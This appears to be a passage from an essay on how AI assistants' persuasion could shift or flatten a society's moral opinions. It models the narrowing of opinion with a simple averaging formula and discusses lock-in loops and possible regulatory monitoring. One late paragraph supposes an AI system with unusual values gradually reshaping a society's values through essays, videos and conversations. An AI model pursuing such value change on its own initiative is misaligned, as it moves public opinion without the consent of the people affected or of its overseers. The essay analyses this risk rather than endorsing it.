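Someone who wants an exception for unjust preferences must say who decides which preferences are unjust. The philosopher Uma Narayan writes about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and standing it gives them. An AI developer on another continent might see their preferences as products of oppression and try to correct them. Some of the women might be grateful, but a rule that lets the developer decide would not protect the others.

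A rate limit that applied only to pushing someone towards a conclusion would reduce the conflict. The adviser could tell the abused wife immediately about the law, shelters and other women's experiences. It could also help her think through her situation. The philosopher Diana Meyers describes education programmes that did this for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture.

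This isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide who receives such help and which lives they imagine. Still, a limit's neutrality depends on what it leaves in place, so the objection is much weaker against a limit on two campaign chatbots that start from similar positions than against one that protects an existing injustice.

### When a whole society changes

The popular assistant passes the four conditions so easily because they mostly concern one person at a time. If its effects last and accumulate, the average user will have moved 10 points after twenty years. Suppose users' opinions are at first normally distributed around the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The share who lean towards thinking that eating meat is wrong then rises from 50% to about 66%, which is enough to change laws, menus and school lessons.

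No experiment has shown such a build-up. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary human influence, but they had no human persuaders to compare it with.

Any user could stop using the assistant and return to her old view, but she could not restore the society in which most people shared it. Some values depend on other people sharing them. A family can decide to keep Sunday as a day of rest again, but the shops will be open, the school will schedule matches and friends will be at work. The change also becomes harder to measure. People who never used the assistant still hear from those who did, so comparing users with non-users underestimates its effect. The change also affects non-users and future children, who never consented to it.

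Churches, newspapers and novelists also change societies without everyone's consent, but their audiences hear from their rivals too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites growing evidence that AI models produce similar outputs and that people's language is shifting towards those outputs. The outputs may be similar partly because training on human ratings combines different people's preferences through something like a vote, which loses the range of opinion.

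A population can lose its variety even if the assistant has no cause to promote. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses averaging models to study how this could happen with writing style. A simple version for opinions moves each person a fraction a of the way towards the assistant's position m every year:

new opinion = (1 − a) × old opinion + a × m.

After n years, the spread of opinion is (1 − a)ⁿ times its original size. With a = 0.05, a standard deviation of 25 points shrinks to about 9 in twenty years. If m is the population's average, it never moves, so a cap on shifts in the average would not catch this narrowing. Someone who starts 25 points from the average moves only 1.25 points in the first year.

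*Linguistic Monoculture* also examines when personalised assistants would preserve variety. In the simple version, they would if each person's m were her original opinion. But each assistant would then pull its user back whenever she began to change her mind, so the society would keep its variety by locking its members into their original opinions.

Future training could feed the effect back into the models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes such a loop in language, perspective and reasoning. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs, until the population converges on false beliefs. It reports real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs, but this is not yet evidence that societies end up locked in.

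Its definition of lock-in, a dominant and persistent position for some set of ideas, also covers cases that people don't usually worry about. For example, the belief that the Earth orbits the Sun is dominant and persistent, but it would be harmfully locked in only if people could no longer discover that it was wrong.

An AI system with unusual values could also change a society without deceiving anyone or seizing power. It could write essays, make videos, coin phrases that catch on, or take its values for granted in millions of conversations a day. A system too weak to take control might still have reason to do this. People could see what it was doing and argue back, which they can't do when a system hides its aims. But if it went slowly, stated its purpose and talked only to willing users, nobody would have grounds under the four conditions to stop it.

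Protecting a society therefore requires measures that no individual user can take. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists what a loss of diversity depends on, including how few companies provide the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how far the models personalise, and how closely people follow their advice. Regulators could monitor most of these conditions without ruling on moral questions such as the ethics of eating meat. They would have to compare the models' answers as well as count the companies, because five assistants that all lean the same way on a moral question would offer little more choice than one.
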